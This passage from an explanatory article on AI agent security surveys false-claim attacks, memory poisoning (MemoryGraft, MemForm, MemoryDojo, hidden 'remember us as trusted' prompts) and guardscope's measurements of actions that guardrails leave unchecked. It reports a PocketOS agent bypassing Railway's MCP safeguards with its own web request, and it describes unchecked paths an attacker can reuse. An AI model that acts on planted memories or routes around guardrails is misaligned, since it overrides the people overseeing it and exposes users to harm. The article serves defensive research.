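| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

For all 19 models, the warning about the source worked better than the fact-check. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more sceptical. The defence would also be harder in practice. The test cases were fictional, so the evidence against each document must have been supplied with them, whereas a real guardrail would have to find it. That takes extra searches and model calls, so Schlichtkrull suggests checking only claims where an error would have serious consequences.

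Acting on a false claim does more harm than repeating it. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested assistants with scenarios in which a user describes a message, supplies the details needed for a tool call, and asks the assistant to handle it. The assistants carried out the harmful action 72 per cent of the time with false notices written for the test, and 79 per cent of the time with 30 real claims that fact-checkers had rated false and that called for a specific action. These notices call for action, as genuine ones do, and the user wants the assistant to act on them.

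For the mail assistant's firm, the typical case would be a letter claiming that a supplier has a new bank account. The firm can check this without a general fact-checker by comparing the account number with its supplier records and calling the supplier on a number it already has. A false statement about something the firm keeps no records on is harder to catch, and OpenAI concedes that even Lockdown Mode can't rule out wrong answers.

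### False memories

A false statement can do harm for much longer if the agent stores it. Some agents keep notes on past tasks and consult them for similar ones. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an attack in which ordinary-looking documentation contains invented records of successful work. A record might describe how skipping a security test solved a problem. The agent saves these records as experience and later retrieves them as trusted examples. The attacker gives no explicit harmful instruction, and the agent's behaviour stays altered until someone cleans the memory.

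A guardrail could check each note when the agent saves it, but this may not catch both kinds of attack that *MemForm* (2026) distinguishes. In "content poisoning", the attacker controls the note itself. In "evidence poisoning", the attacker fabricates the records from which the agent draws its own lesson, so the note may be a sensible conclusion from false evidence.

Even true records can mislead an agent if someone influences which ones it keeps in memory. Suppose a support agent once merged two customers' tickets without verifying that they belonged together, and it turned out well. If its memory holds only such successes, the agent may learn that verification is unnecessary. Neither an injection filter nor a fact-checker would find anything wrong with any single record.

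Other attacks on memory use instructions. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) tested five memory systems on 155 long tasks and found that attackers could poison all of them, though the effects on later behaviour varied widely. Companies already do something similar for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button submits a request that also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The instruction arrives as the user's own message, so a filter that scans only outside content wouldn't examine it, and the leak filter has no private data to find.

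Labels like those in FIDES could help if the software stored them with each note. A note based on an outside document would stay marked as untrusted in later sessions, and the user could delete everything that came from one bad source. But the labels wouldn't reveal a misleading selection of the agent's own true records.

### Actions that no guardrail checks

The PocketOS agent also bypassed safeguards that Railway had built. Railway offers an MCP server with a fixed set of tools, but the agent wrote its own web request, which a guardrail in front of the MCP server would not have checked.

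Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure such gaps. It first uses a guardrail's source code to predict which of the fifteen possible paths the guardrail can check. It then runs fifteen fixed actions and compares the guardrail's log with a record from a sensor in the operating system's kernel. An action counts as checked if the guardrail made a decision about it, as prevented if something else, such as a firewall, blocked it, and as bypassed if it took effect without any decision. No language model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.

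The researchers tested eight arrangements with the agent software Pi, and one of them also with OpenClaw. The guardrails included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks traffic between an agent and its tool servers; Pi's own permission checks; and ActPlane, which works in the kernel.

| Guardrails | Tool calls checked (of 7) | Other actions checked (of 8) | Actions unchecked (of 15) |
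|---|---|---|---|
| Pi's permission checks and Microsoft's toolkit | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| ActPlane | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The other actions were direct file changes, new processes, network connections and attempts to read credentials. Adding Microsoft's toolkit to Pi's permission checks gave the guardrails more information about some tool calls but covered no additional actions. ActPlane covered almost exactly the actions they missed, so the three together should check 14 of the 15. The remaining action is a type of network message that ActPlane doesn't yet monitor.

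The 8 in 15 figure describes only the chosen actions and doesn't estimate how often real agents escape their guardrails. The guardrail may also have made the wrong decision about an action counted as "checked". For example, a kernel check records which address a program contacts but not what it sends, so it would have recorded postmark-mcp's connection to Postmark but missed the hidden recipient.

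If a guardrail checks a share *c* of harmful actions and stops a share *d* of those it checks, the share that gets through is 1 − *c* × *d*. If harmful actions were distributed like the fifteen in guardscope, a guardrail that checked seven of the fifteen and stopped all seven would let 53 per cent through, while one that checked fourteen and missed a fifth of those would let 25 per cent through.

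In this formula, poor detection matters as much as poor coverage. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, PIGuard caught almost none of AgentDojo's attacks, so running it on every tool result would achieve very little there. Liu found that PIGuard caught nearly every injection in another collection, BIPIA, at the same false positive rate. Developers therefore need to test detection on text similar to what their own agent handles.

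When there is an attacker, missing coverage is a more serious fault than imperfect detection. A guardrail with a 5 per cent miss rate stops most attempts and raises alarms, but an attacker who finds an unchecked path can use it every time without setting off that guardrail. The guardrail's published miss rate and log don't include those actions, so the company may believe it has had no attacks.

Gaps in a guardrail's coverage are also easier to find than its wrong decisions. Before each run, guardscope tries an action that the guardrail must refuse, and continues only if the refusal appears in the log. A company could regularly run the same test on every path its agent can use.
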